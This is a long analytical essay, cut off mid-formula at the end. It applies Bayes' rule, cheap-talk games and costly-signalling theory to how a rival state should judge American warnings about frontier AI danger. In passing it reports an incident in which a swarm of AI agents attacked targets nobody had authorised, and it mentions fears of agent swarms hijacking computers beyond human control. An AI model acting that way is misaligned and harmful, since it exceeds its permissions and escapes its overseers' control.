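# How a skeptical state should weigh a rival's warnings about AI danger: costly signals and Bayesian updating

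## Why a rival's warning about AI is hard to weigh

A government that receives a warning from a rival has to decide how far to believe a party it distrusts. The warnings considered here concern frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Several heads of the American companies that build these systems, along with many of their staff, say that development is moving dangerously fast, and some of them want limits that would bind China as well as the United States. A rival government must then judge the danger hypothesis, the claim that continued frontier AI development carries a catastrophic risk large enough to justify mutual limits. Probability theory provides a rule for how much a warning should change the government's belief in this hypothesis. Game theory, the study of choices by parties who each anticipate the other's, helps to predict who would issue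 the warning and why.

A small example shows most of the difficulty. Country A builds the best AI systems in the world, and country B is some months behind. Country A announces that frontier AI has become dangerous and proposes that both countries stop training more capable systems. If both comply, A stays ahead for as long as the limits hold. Country A is therefore an interested sender, meaning that it gains if B believes the warning, whether or not the warning is true. Country B, the receiver, is a skeptical state because it thought the danger unlikely to begin with and now also suspects A's motives, but the warning may still be true.

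Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, gave a warning of roughly this kind in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). The Chinese foreign ministry's reply is in the headline of Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). China's top models trail the American frontier by several months or more, according to Brookings, a Washington think tank. A few months before Amodei's warning, Anthropic's *2028* (2026) urged American policymakers to tighten chip controls and so "lock in a 12-24 month lead", adding that safety talks with China go best when the American advantage is large. Anthropic defends this on safety grounds, arguing that companies in a neck-and-neck race feel pressure to release models without prudent precautions. But a company would ask for such a lead whether it sincerely feared both the technology and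 the Chinese government or feared only its competitors, so B can learn very little from the request about which kind of company it is dealing with.

The race itself does some of this damage. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a 2026 paper in machine learning, describes two competing AI laboratories, each with private evidence about the risk. Each must decide whether to undertake a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. A laboratory that discloses selectively, to make the danger look worse, can undermine trust in whatever it shares. Rivals who suspect inflation then fail to act even on good evidence. (In the same model, fear of losing the race can also hold a laboratory back when the warning is compelling, which is a problem of action more than of belief.)

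What B believes matters partly because A may be unable to force it to slow down by means such as cutting off its chips. A preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, models the race as a game between a leader and a laggard. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the laggard sprints. According to *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, a column in The New Indian Express, that outcome ends when the laggard comes to see catastrophe as worse, not when its chip supply falls. If that is right, whether limits can work depends largely on what B believes.

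### Bayes' rule in odds form

Bayes' rule is the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 5% is odds of 1 to 19. The rule is then a single multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are B's odds before the warning, and the posterior odds are the odds B should hold afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability that A would issue the warning if the danger hypothesis were true, divided by the probability that A would issue it if the hypothesis were false.

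Take first a sender with no stake in the matter. If the danger is real, this sender warns with probability 0.9, its hit rate h. If the danger is not real, it still warns with probability 0.1, its false-alarm rate f. The likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.1, or 9. A receiver who starts at 1 to 19 moves to 9 to 19, a probability of about 32%. (The 5% and the 32% are probabilities that the risk is large enough to justify limits. They are not estimates of the chance of catastrophe itself, which could be small and still justify a good deal.)

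If the sender would have given the same warning in a safe world, the warning has a likelihood ratio of 1. B should then not change its estimate of the danger, however frightening the warning sounds.

B also does not have to take its prior from A. Rao (2026), in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*, reported that China's minister of state security wrote in September 2026 that AI posed six principal risks, including a threat to the security of the political regime. According to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*, the country's cyberspace regulator has a safety framework that stresses the need to monitor whether the technology could move beyond human control. So a government can distrust an American executive's motives and still worry about AI for its own reasons. B should account for its distrust of the sender in the likelihood ratio rather than by lowering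 its prior.

### Sincerity and accuracy

Arguments about a warning like A's tend to confuse whether A believes the warning (sincerity) with whether the warning is true (accuracy). All four combinations can occur. For example, A could cynically exaggerate a danger that turns out to be real.

Someone who stands to gain from a warning may still believe it, so motive is a poor guide even to sincerity. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but also points out that Anthropic is winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. The companies that talk up an AI race with China also have mixed motives, and they sound alike from outside. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* allows that some of them are true believers, while others want government contracts, looser regulation or investment returns.

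Even if B could prove that A is sincere, B would learn only that A believes the warning. That belief is evidence of danger only to the extent that it responds to the facts, and even honest experts can be wrong. The size of the gap between sincerity and accuracy is easier to see once the formula includes bias.

### The discount for bias

Let q be the probability that the sender would warn regardless of the facts. With the remaining probability, 1−q, it looks at the evidence and behaves like the disinterested sender above. A warning can reach B by either route, so:

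- if the danger is real, the probability of a warning is q + (1−q)h;
- if the danger is not real, the probability of a warning is q + (1−q)f.

Dividing the one by the other gives the discounted likelihood ratio:

(q + (1−q)h) / (q + (1−q)f)

Suppose there is a 50% chance (q) that the rival would warn whether or not the danger is real. Otherwise, it warns 90% of the time when the danger is real (h) and 10% of the time when it isn't (f). The overall probability of a warning is then 0.95 if the danger is real and 0.55 if it isn't. The ratio is about 1.7, compared with 9 for a disinterested sender, so the rival's warning raises a 5% prior to only about 8%.

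The ratio can never exceed 1/q, because the top of the fraction is a probability, which cannot be more than 1, and the bottom cannot fall below q. Greater expertise cannot raise this limit. Even an infallible observer, with h at 1 and f at 0, has a ratio of only 2 if it has an even chance of warning regardless of what it observes. The table keeps h at 0.9 and f at 0.1 and changes only q.

| Chance of warning regardless (q) | Likelihood ratio | Ceiling (1/q) | A 5% prior becomes |
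|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.00 | none | 32% |
| 0.1 | 4.79 | 10 | 20% |
| 0.25 | 2.85 | 4 | 13% |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 2 | 8% |
| 0.75 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 6% |
| 0.9 | 1.09 | 1.11 | 5% |

Most of the drop in the ratio occurs at low levels of suspicion. A one-in-ten suspicion of bias roughly halves it. Raising B's belief from 5% to even odds would take a ratio of 19, so even an infallible sender would need a q of no more than 1/19 (a little over 5%), and few governments would assign a rival a q that low.

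If the bias is a lasting trait of the sender, a second warning adds little. Even when it rests on fresh evidence, it raises the combined likelihood ratio only from 1.73 to 1.79, because a biased sender would have issued it anyway. Silence is more informative. A sender that is biased towards alarm stays quiet only when it has looked at the facts, so its silence needs no discount for bias. The likelihood ratio is then (1−h)/(1−f), or 1/9, and B should lower its estimate from 5% to about 0.6%.

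The numbers are illustrative. Nobody has measured q for a government or an AI company, and a skeptical state will probably guess high. But as long as h is greater than f and q is less than 1, the ratio stays above 1, so a warning from even a heavily biased sender should raise B's estimate a little. For the warning to make a government *less* worried, it would need some further reason, such as a belief that A warns mostly when there is nothing to fear.

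A sender may warn regardless of the facts because it is scheming or because it holds a fixed conviction that no evidence would shift. If scheming accounts for 0.3 of the 0.5 and conviction for 0.2, proof that A is sincere removes only the 0.3. The ratio then rises to 2.6 and B's estimate to 12%, compared with 8% without the proof. Poor judgement can wipe out this modest gain. An unbiased sender that raises the alarm in nine dangerous worlds out of ten, but also in six safe worlds out of ten, has a ratio of 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, which is worse than that of the half-biased sender with good judgement.

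The warning also changes what B thinks of A. In the worked case, where B's prior for the danger is 5%, an unbiased sender would warn only 14% of the time, while a biased one would warn whether or not the danger was real. The warning therefore raises B's probability that A is biased from 50% to about 88%, but raises its probability of the danger by only three points. B has reasoned correctly, and the larger shift follows from its initial belief that the danger was unlikely.

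People seem to revise their views of a claim and its source together, roughly as in a model by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann. When Madsen, Hahn and Pilditch tested the model, participants at first lowered their opinion of a source who reported something improbable, as it predicts. *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content* (Collins, Hahn and colleagues, 2018) describes the general pattern, in which people judge a message partly by its source and the source partly by the message. These experiments tested individuals, so the results may not hold for a foreign ministry.

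### Who the sender is

So far "A" has been one party with one q. In practice, a warning from the leading AI power comes from several parties with different interests. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, makes the general point that private firms lead much of AI innovation and that their incentives may differ from those of the state where they are based. It adds that messages from the public and private sectors can reinforce or contradict one another.

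In 2026, American statements about AI danger contradicted one another, even within the government. As executives called for a slowdown in September, President Trump called the fear of an AI takeover a "hoax", Mint reported. In November he vowed to oppose any "globalist regulation" of AI and called it "almost completely good", though with some bad elements that need watching, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Yet Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was at that time preparing talks with Beijing on how to test advanced models and how to alert each other to serious incidents.

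A government bent on winning the race has a motive to play the danger down, so B should discount its denials too. Suppose B thinks there is an even chance that Washington would deny the danger regardless of the facts, and keeps h and f the same. A denial then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.58 and lowers B's estimate of the danger from 5% to 3%. If B also hears a company's warning and treats the two statements as independent, they cancel exactly and B is back at 5%. A warning from such a government would have the full ratio of 9, since a bias towards denial would never lead it to warn.

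The companies' allegiances are also hard to read. In June 2026, the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the National Security Agency to work on offensive cyber operations. That same month, the Commerce Department ordered the company to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models. Beijing could find evidence that Anthropic is an arm of the American state or that it is the state's adversary. Individuals' public messages also shift. Transformer recounts that after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement telling Trump that America must win the "AI War". VOA reported that in November 2026 Wang, by then Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay on the risk that humanity loses control of superintelligence.

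Scientists and engineers at the companies are a separate sender. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. These employees know the systems at first hand and do not set company strategy, but their pay depends on it.

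Warnings also come from organizations that test AI models, some of which are government agencies. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests under a common technique for defeating safeguards, compared with 8% for American reference models. Anthropic cited those figures in its case for a larger American lead, so a Chinese reader encounters a rival government's technical finding in a rival company's policy argument. Other testers are independent, such as METR, which Amodei named as a candidate to place evaluators inside AI companies. Amodei (2026) reported in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun to work with such evaluators by November 2026. Independent testers have less to gain from alarm than a company does, though they depend on companies for access.

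A receiver therefore has to decide whom to trust and how much, and reasonable receivers can decide differently. Henderson and Gebharter's *The role of source reliability in belief polarisation* uses a Bayesian model to show that agents who start with different views of their sources' reliability can move further apart on the same evidence, even when their prior opinions of the hypothesis don't affect how they read that evidence.

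People disagree about what should persuade a skeptical state. On the most dismissive view, q for an interested state is so close to 1 that its words should count for little. Others would look at what A gives up, because a sacrifice that only an alarmed sender would make distinguishes it from a schemer. B could also set A's word aside and count only evidence it can check for itself, or ask whether parties with different interests from A's see the same danger. Some would judge A by its track record, since its past warnings help B estimate h and f.

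## The view that an interested state's words should count for little

The discount formula requires B to guess q, the chance that A would warn whatever the facts. The most dismissive skeptics would guess high, on the grounds that a government or company picks its words for their effect on the listener. On this view, B should work out which words would serve A best before asking whether they are true. Two well-known works of game theory support this view, though the second does so only partly.

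### Incentives to misrepresent

In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asks why states sometimes fight when war brings losses to both sides and they should be able to find a settlement they both prefer. Suppose states A and B dispute a prize worth 1, A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would suffer losses worth 0.1 from fighting. A can then expect 0.5 from a war and B can expect 0.3, so any deal that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 of the prize leaves neither side worse off than war would.

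Part of Fearon's answer is that each side has private information about its own strength and resolve, along with an incentive to misrepresent it. A weak state that passes for a strong one gets better terms. B knows this and discounts what A tells it, even when A is telling the truth. One of Fearon's examples is the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, which Russian leaders expected to win easily, while Japan's leaders privately rated their own chances at about even. Japan could not correct Russia's estimate just by announcing its strength, because a weaker Japan would have announced the same thing.

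The argument applies fairly directly to AI. A knows more than B about what A's own most advanced systems can do. Both countries may prefer some limit on AI to an unrestrained race, but the terms B accepts will depend on how dangerous B thinks the race is. A can therefore get better terms by overstating the danger.

The two cases differ, however, because Fearon's states are dividing a prize, so each gains what the other gives up. An AI catastrophe would hurt both A and B, which gives A some reason to want B well informed. The skeptic therefore needs to show how much honest communication is possible when interests only partly overlap.

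### How much a biased sender can communicate

Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel answered that question in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982), the founding paper on cheap talk, meaning statements that require no sacrifice to make and that nobody can check. Their standard example fits the AI case if x is how strict B would want limits on AI to be if it knew all the facts, from 0 (no limits) to 1 (a complete halt). B starts out thinking every value of x is equally likely. A knows x and sends B a message, and B then chooses limits y.

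B's loss is (y − x)², so B wants y to equal x. A's loss is (y − x − b)², so A always wants limits stricter than B does by a fixed amount b, perhaps because limits preserve its lead. This amount is A's bias.

A cannot credibly report an exact number if it has any bias. If x is 0.5 and b is 0.1, A wants limits of 0.6. If B believed whatever number it heard, A would report 0.6. B would learn to subtract 0.1, A would then report 0.7, and so on without end.

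Vague messages can still be credible. Suppose A has only two, "low" and "high", with a cut-off c between them. On hearing "low", B knows only that x lies between 0 and c, so it picks the middle of that range, c/2. On hearing "high", it picks (1 + c)/2. The cut-off holds only if A is indifferent between the two messages when x is exactly c, so A's preferred limits, c + b, must lie halfway between B's two responses. This gives c = ½ − 2b. If b is 0.1, the cut-off is 0.3, and B responds with 0.15 to "low" and 0.65 to "high".

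If x is 0.25, A would like limits of 0.35. Saying "low" leads to limits of 0.15, which is 0.2 too lenient for A, while saying "high" leads to 0.65, which is 0.3 too strict. A therefore tells the truth and says "low", because exaggerating would leave the limits further from what it wants.

With more than two messages, the same condition applies at every cut-off, and each range has to be longer than the one below it by 4b. Across N ranges those extra lengths add up to 2N(N − 1)b. They have to fit on a scale of length 1, so the number of distinguishable messages is the largest N for which

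2N(N − 1)b < 1

At b = 0.1, two messages pass the test (0.4), but three fail (1.2). At b = 0.25, even two fail. The table's last column gives the share of B's expected squared error that A's messages remove, compared with hearing nothing.

| Bias (b) | Most messages that survive | Cut-offs | B's error removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13, 0.47 | 81% |
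| 0.1 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

The bottom row supports the skeptic. When A wants limits stricter than B's ideal by at least a quarter of the scale, its words give B no information, however much A knows. The middle rows give the skeptic less support. With a bias of 0.1, A has only two usable messages, yet they remove most of B's error.

But B may not get even that much, because every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium. If A chooses its words without regard to x, B learns nothing from them and is right to ignore them. Since B ignores them, A gains nothing by choosing them more carefully. Neither side can do better by changing its behaviour alone, at any level of bias, even zero. A government that has decided never to listen to a rival can therefore be consistent, and its refusal removes the rival's reason to say anything informative.

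Babbling is a poor outcome for both sides, though. Crawford and Sobel show that before A learns x, both expect to do better in the equilibrium with the most messages. If B ignores A's messages when b is 0.1, it forgoes 63% of what it could have gained. The model also assumes that A knows x and B knows b. In the AI case, A is unsure how dangerous its systems are, and B can only guess at A's bias.

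### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

The nearest real case is the September essay in which Amodei called for slower development. He gives two reasons for alarm. First, he writes that AI has advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer because AI systems increasingly help build their successors. Second, he cites the incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked computers.

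He proposes three steps: outside evaluators within each company, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible". Anthropic immediately committed to the first step.

Amodei's terms for China are much harder. WYSO's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes him arguing that America and everyone else would be in grave danger if China took the lead in AI. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, quotes his request that Washington "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China". He expects such measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years", as quoted in People's Daily Online's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026). One merit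 he claims for coordinated pacing is that companies could do the safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI".

In Crawford and Sobel's terms, Amodei has announced his bias. That is candid, but it doesn't make the bias any smaller.

China's foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, replied on 14 September that all parties should promote open and inclusive AI, and that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance, according to *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance* (Chen, 2026). The Chinese wording is narrower than the English, which sounds like a dismissal of the danger. *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business news service 第一财经, reports that Guo objected to the spread of "threat narratives" (威胁叙事) when asked about American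 companies' claims that Chinese AI threatens the United States. So he may have been rejecting Amodei's claims about China rather than his claims about AI. The next day the ministry added that no single country or company could produce an effective solution.

*Targeting China's AI*, a commentary in the state-run newspaper Global Times, was blunter. It says the essay looks like a rational statement about safety but has a "hidden agenda" and amounts to a "Cold War playbook". On this reading, Amodei wants to choke off China first and negotiate from a wider lead afterwards. But the commentary also counts "technological runaway" among the challenges facing all of humanity. A later Global Times opinion piece, by the director of a cyberspace-governance institute at Fudan University, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for the two countries to cooperate on incident reporting and on tests of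 AI agents. The director worries that the language of arms control could "package unilateral constraints" and write existing disparities into international rules.

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University made a more careful version of the charge in *中国回应AI“放缓论”倡多边主义*, a report in the Singapore daily 联合早报. Sun said the measures Amodei wants can have a legitimate basis in security and intellectual property, but easily turn into competition policy if the final test is whether they delay Chinese AI. This distinction helps B separate the parts of the essay by how far A's interests and B's diverge. Their interests are close to opposite on chip sales, so b is large and Beijing should give very little weight to Amodei's arguments for a ban. They overlap a good deal on whether swarms of agents can slip out of human control, so B could reasonably listen to him on that subject.

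Amodei was already arguing for chip controls before either of the developments that he says alarmed him in 2026. In early 2025, he told ChinaTalk that DeepSeek's releases made export controls "even more existentially important." His wish for the controls therefore can't be evidence of those developments.

Few readers in China probably separate the two subjects. ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* describes a widely shared post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek. Liu plainly takes AI's power seriously, since he expects it to match his own specialist programming within six months to a year. But he also wrote that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and he likened Anthropic's control of the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb first. Commenters on Chinese forums called Amodei's talk of major risks alarmist. In ChinaTalk's account,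 the Chinese researchers who have the closest contact with the American AI community are coming to think that only anti-Chinese ideology drives that community. A reader who believes this will set q close to 1 for every claim an American company makes, including those where the two countries' interests overlap.

### Bias has a direction

The main reply to the skeptic is that B can use the direction of the sender's bias. A sender that leans towards strict limits is far more informative when it recommends lenient ones. In the two-message example, B would choose limits of 0.5 before hearing anything. Hearing "high" raises its choice to 0.65, but hearing "low" lowers it to 0.15.

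The worked case gave the same result. With q at 0.5, a warning has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7, while silence or an explicit "no danger" has a ratio of 1/9. Either would lower a receiver's probability of danger from 50% to 10%. The ratio would still be 1/9 if q were 0.9, although B would hear "no danger" less often.

Randall Calvert went further in *The Value of Biased Information* (1985), showing that it can be rational for a decision-maker to consult an adviser who shares their leanings, because only that adviser's dissent would be enough to change their mind. In his model, the decision-maker must choose between two options and relies on advisers to reduce a complicated subject to a simple recommendation.

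Suppose B puts the danger at 5% and will accept limits only if it comes to think the danger more likely than not. The disinterested sender's warning raises B's estimate to 32%, which is too low to change its decision. A second sender is reluctant to warn and does so only on overwhelming evidence, in half of dangerous worlds and one safe world in a hundred. Its warning has a likelihood ratio of 50 and raises B's estimate to 72%. Only this second sender could change B's decision, even though it is the worse detector, since it misses half of all real dangers and its silence lowers B's estimate only to 2.6%.

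A skeptical state should therefore pay most attention to warnings from those who would rather not give them, such as its own AI developers or a rival government bent on racing. Such warnings will be rare. If the rival government is biased towards denial with q at 0.5, B should expect a warning from it only about 7% of the time.

All of this depends on B knowing which way the sender leans. If q stays at 0.5 and a biased sender certainly leans towards denial, a warning has the full ratio of 9. If there is one chance in ten that a biased sender leans towards alarm, the ratio falls to 5. At even odds it falls to 2.3, not much higher than the 1.7 for a sender known to favour alarm. A dispute about whose interests a warning serves should therefore greatly affect how far B believes it.

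### Which way the companies lean

Most critics of the American companies think it obvious that their warnings should count for little. Some say the warnings are marketing. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, told the Global Times that technology companies have strong short-term incentives to portray AI as more powerful, mysterious and even dangerous than it is. People's Daily Online reports his argument that a company looks like "strategic infrastructure" if it makes a technology on which civilization depends, which raises its political importance and its valuation. The financial motive is large. Karpf notes that Anthropic, as it prepares to sell shares, is boasting of a total addressable market of $30 trillion.

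A second version alleges regulatory capture, in which a company seeks rules that hurt its competitors more than itself. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University said that Amodei wants further restrictions because cheap, open Chinese models threaten Anthropic's closed ones. In the United States, the investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of making a case to "stop open source" and concentrate power with Anthropic. An opinion piece in The Daily Wire argues that the company uses export controls as a "rhetorical cudgel" for broader rules that would entrench its position, though its author supports closing loopholes in those controls.

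The marketing charge explains why companies claim that AI is enormously powerful. It explains less well why a company would admit that it can't fully control its product, since businesses that buy AI agents presumably want agents that follow instructions. Amodei writes that incidents similar to the Hugging Face attack, though less severe, have happened at Anthropic. That admission runs against the company's interest in selling its models, so B should discount it less than the rest of the essay. The capture charge explains the companies' requests better than their admissions. For example, a rich company can comply with a rule requiring outside evaluators more easily than a small one can.

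It is sometimes hard to tell whether a statement goes against the speaker's interest. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei named AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, and called this "somewhat awkward" for the head of one to say. The statement appears to go against his interest, but a company that expects to cope well with regulation loses little by calling its whole industry dangerous. Quartz described the same essay as partly a "positioning statement".

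Amodei's change of mind about slowing down is just as ambiguous. He writes that the idea made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for the extra time to be much use. A sender who would call for limits regardless of the facts would presumably have done so then too, so the change is some evidence that q is below 1. But his company's position changed along with the facts. A pause in 2023 would have preserved OpenAI's lead, while by 2026, according to Karpf, Anthropic was winning.

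Other American critics think Amodei's interests, or at least his proposals, favor China, the opposite of what Beijing fears. One column is titled *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026). President Trump called the push for a slowdown a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States. Chinese commentators see the same plan as an attempt to contain China. The American critics focus on the slowdown, which by itself would narrow America's lead, while the Chinese commentators focus on the chip controls, which would widen it.

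Industry figures do not always endorse both the slowdown and the measures against China. According to OhmyNews' *'AI 위협론', 미국과 중국의 입장은 어떻게 다른가*, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk publicly backed the slowdown but did not say that they backed the measures against China. Many in the industry also use the Chinese threat to argue for going faster. Transformer quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who named a Chinese victory as the greatest risk of AI in an essay against safety regulation. The businessman Kevin O'Leary, who wants to build a huge data centre in Utah over local opposition, argued on CNN that if data centre construction stopped, China would take over, according to Common Dreams' *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*. Commercial incentives more usually favour going faster, so a call to slow down is at least partly a statement against interest.

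This suggests that B should not treat the companies as certain to lean towards alarm, though it doesn't show that they lean towards denial overall. It also suggests that a single q for everything a company says is too crude. Beijing has good grounds to discount a request for chip controls almost entirely, but much weaker grounds to discount a company's report that its own agents broke into someone else's systems.

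### Which way the president leans

Trump's remarks at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in November 2026 raise the same problem, but with a reassurance instead of a warning. Speaking in Shenzhen at a meeting chaired by Xi Jinping, he said that AI, which he calls "superintelligence" or SI, was "almost completely good" and that the United States would oppose "anything to control or stifle SI" (Daily Jagran, 2026).

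If Beijing believes that the American state wants to frighten China into a halt that would preserve America's lead, Trump's reassurance is a statement against interest and lowers Beijing's estimate of the danger from 5% to 0.6%. If Beijing instead believes that the American state wants to avoid restrictions in a race it expects to win, his reassurance serves that state's interest and, like the self-serving denial in the earlier example, lowers the estimate only to 3%.

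Trump's explanation favours the second reading. In September he said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, "because whoever wins AI wins", according to NDTV's *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*. A leader who believes this has a strong reason to play down a danger that might justify limits. If Beijing thinks Washington is desperate to stay ahead, it can't consistently take Washington's reassurance at close to face value.

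He did concede to the summit that AI has "some bad elements", "so we have to be very careful". According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), China's foreign ministry also recorded him as calling for cooperation on superintelligence, though its account describes no specific mechanism. By Calvert's reasoning, even a grudging admission from this speaker deserves attention. But the words are too vague to count for much. "Bad elements" could mean fraud or job losses as easily as a loss of human control, and a politician might add such a caveat to a speech about almost any technology.

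A more general difficulty is that if A knows B gives extra credit to reluctant witnesses, A has an incentive to produce some. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, observes that safety concerns went mainstream after the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and gave a public warning. He treats it as irrelevant whether the resignation was part of an orchestrated campaign, and for his purposes it may be. It matters a lot to a suspicious foreign government, because reluctance is easy to fake in words but harder to fake when it involves giving up a job.

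## The view that costs borne by the sender should count

A state can back its warning by giving up something of value, as a researcher does by resigning. If a government would make that sacrifice only when it was alarmed, the sacrifice is a costly signal, and the rival state has grounds to think the warning is sincere.

The economist Michael Spence set out the logic in *Job Market Signaling* (1973). Suppose some workers produce goods worth 2 and others goods worth 1, and employers can't tell them apart. Education teaches nothing useful in this model, but a given course takes able workers half as much effort. Employers pay 2 to anyone who completes a course that costs an able worker 0.75 and a less able one 1.5, and 1 to everyone else. Able workers take the course because the extra wage of 1 exceeds their cost of 0.75, while less able workers don't because their cost is 1.5. The diploma therefore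 identifies the able workers. If the course cost both groups the same, both would make the same choice and the diploma wouldn't distinguish them, however hard the course was.

### Sinking costs and tying hands

Fearon applied this logic to diplomacy in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), which distinguishes two ways for leaders to show that a threat is serious. They can sink costs by spending something they can't get back whatever happens next, as when they mobilize troops. Or they can tie their own hands by creating a penalty for backing down later, for example with a public vow that voters would punish them for breaking. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, and they do better on average by tying their hands, although this brings a greater risk of war.

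Real acts rarely fit one category. Mobilizing troops costs money, but it also improves a country's chances if war comes. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, modeled this second effect and found that bluffing becomes possible again. A military signal is less of a sacrifice if the army is useful to the sender anyway, and an AI restriction that happens to hold back a rival has the same weakness.

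Tying hands has a further problem when the sender is giving a warning rather than a threat. Suppose A's president vows to respect mutual limits on AI and would be humiliated for breaking the vow. The risk of humiliation would deter a schemer who planned to cheat from making the vow. But a schemer who merely wants to stay ahead is happy for both sides to comply, and can make the vow as readily as an alarmed president. The vow therefore helps to persuade B that A will keep the bargain, but is very weak evidence that A is afraid of AI.

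### Four kinds of cost

In *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, Quek (2020) noted that Fearon's two mechanisms differ in whether the sender pays now or later and in whether the payment depends on what the sender does next. Combining these differences gives four possibilities, two of which were new: installment costs and reducible costs. The sender pays installment costs later, whatever it does. If the United States builds a nuclear base in an ally's territory, construction is a sunk cost and upkeep is an installment cost. The sender pays reducible costs now but can recover some or all of them by keeping its word. A government that threatens war and builds bomb shelters is paying a reducible cost, because the shelters will cut its losses if it does fight.

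Quek then tested all four mechanisms on 1,707 American adults recruited online in December 2017. Everyone read that Country X had threatened to go to war with Country Z over territory. Each participant saw one mechanism and one level of cost (0, 2 or 10, where 10 meant "extremely costly") and rated how likely X was to carry out its threat, from 0 to 6. The table gives the average ratings alongside examples from CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which applied the mechanisms to AI.

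| Mechanism | When the sender pays | AI example | Cost 0 | Cost 2 | Cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building facilities to test AI | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tying hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Installment costs | Later, whatever it does | Keeping account of how data centres use AI chips | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
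| Reducible costs | Now, but recoverable | Investing in models that people can interpret | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

High sunk costs and high tied-hands costs both made the threat more believable than a costless one. High installment costs also made it more believable, but not by a statistically significant amount, possibly because people discount future costs. Low costs helped only when they were reducible. Under the other three mechanisms, scores dipped slightly with low costs, though the dips could be chance. This fits Fearon's suspicion that a half-hearted signal might reveal a lack of resolve.

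The experiments are weak evidence for how the four rank, however. At a cost of 0, all four versions describe the same thing, a threat that costs X nothing, yet the average rating ranges from 3.11 to 4.45. That gap, which can only come from the wording or from chance, is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Reducible costs also end up almost level with tied hands (4.95 and 4.91), so their steep rise is due in large part to a low starting rating. Participants were also judging whether X would carry out its threat, not whether a claim about the world was true.

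CSET's examples have a different weakness as signals of alarm. Interpretable models are easier to fix and presumably easier to sell, so a company with no fear of catastrophe might well invest in them. The same is true of test facilities. But the report is about intentions in general, including those behind military AI and the release of language models, and alarm is only one thing a sender might want to show. The report also warns that the two sides may not count costs the same way. American promotion of "democratic AI" can strain relations with partners who don't share democratic values, a cost Washington may not have intended. Companies may also think about costs differently from governments.

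### When a sacrifice separates the alarmed from the scheming

A sacrifice is informative only if an alarmed sender would make it and a schemer wouldn't. Let c be what a self-restriction costs A. Let g be the side-gain it brings A, such as a slowed rival, and let v be the value to A of being believed. A sender that restricts itself loses c, gets back g and, if B is persuaded, gains v. It will therefore go ahead whenever v is at least as large as the net cost, c − g. The two types behave differently only if

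v (alarmed sender) ≥ c − g > v (schemer)

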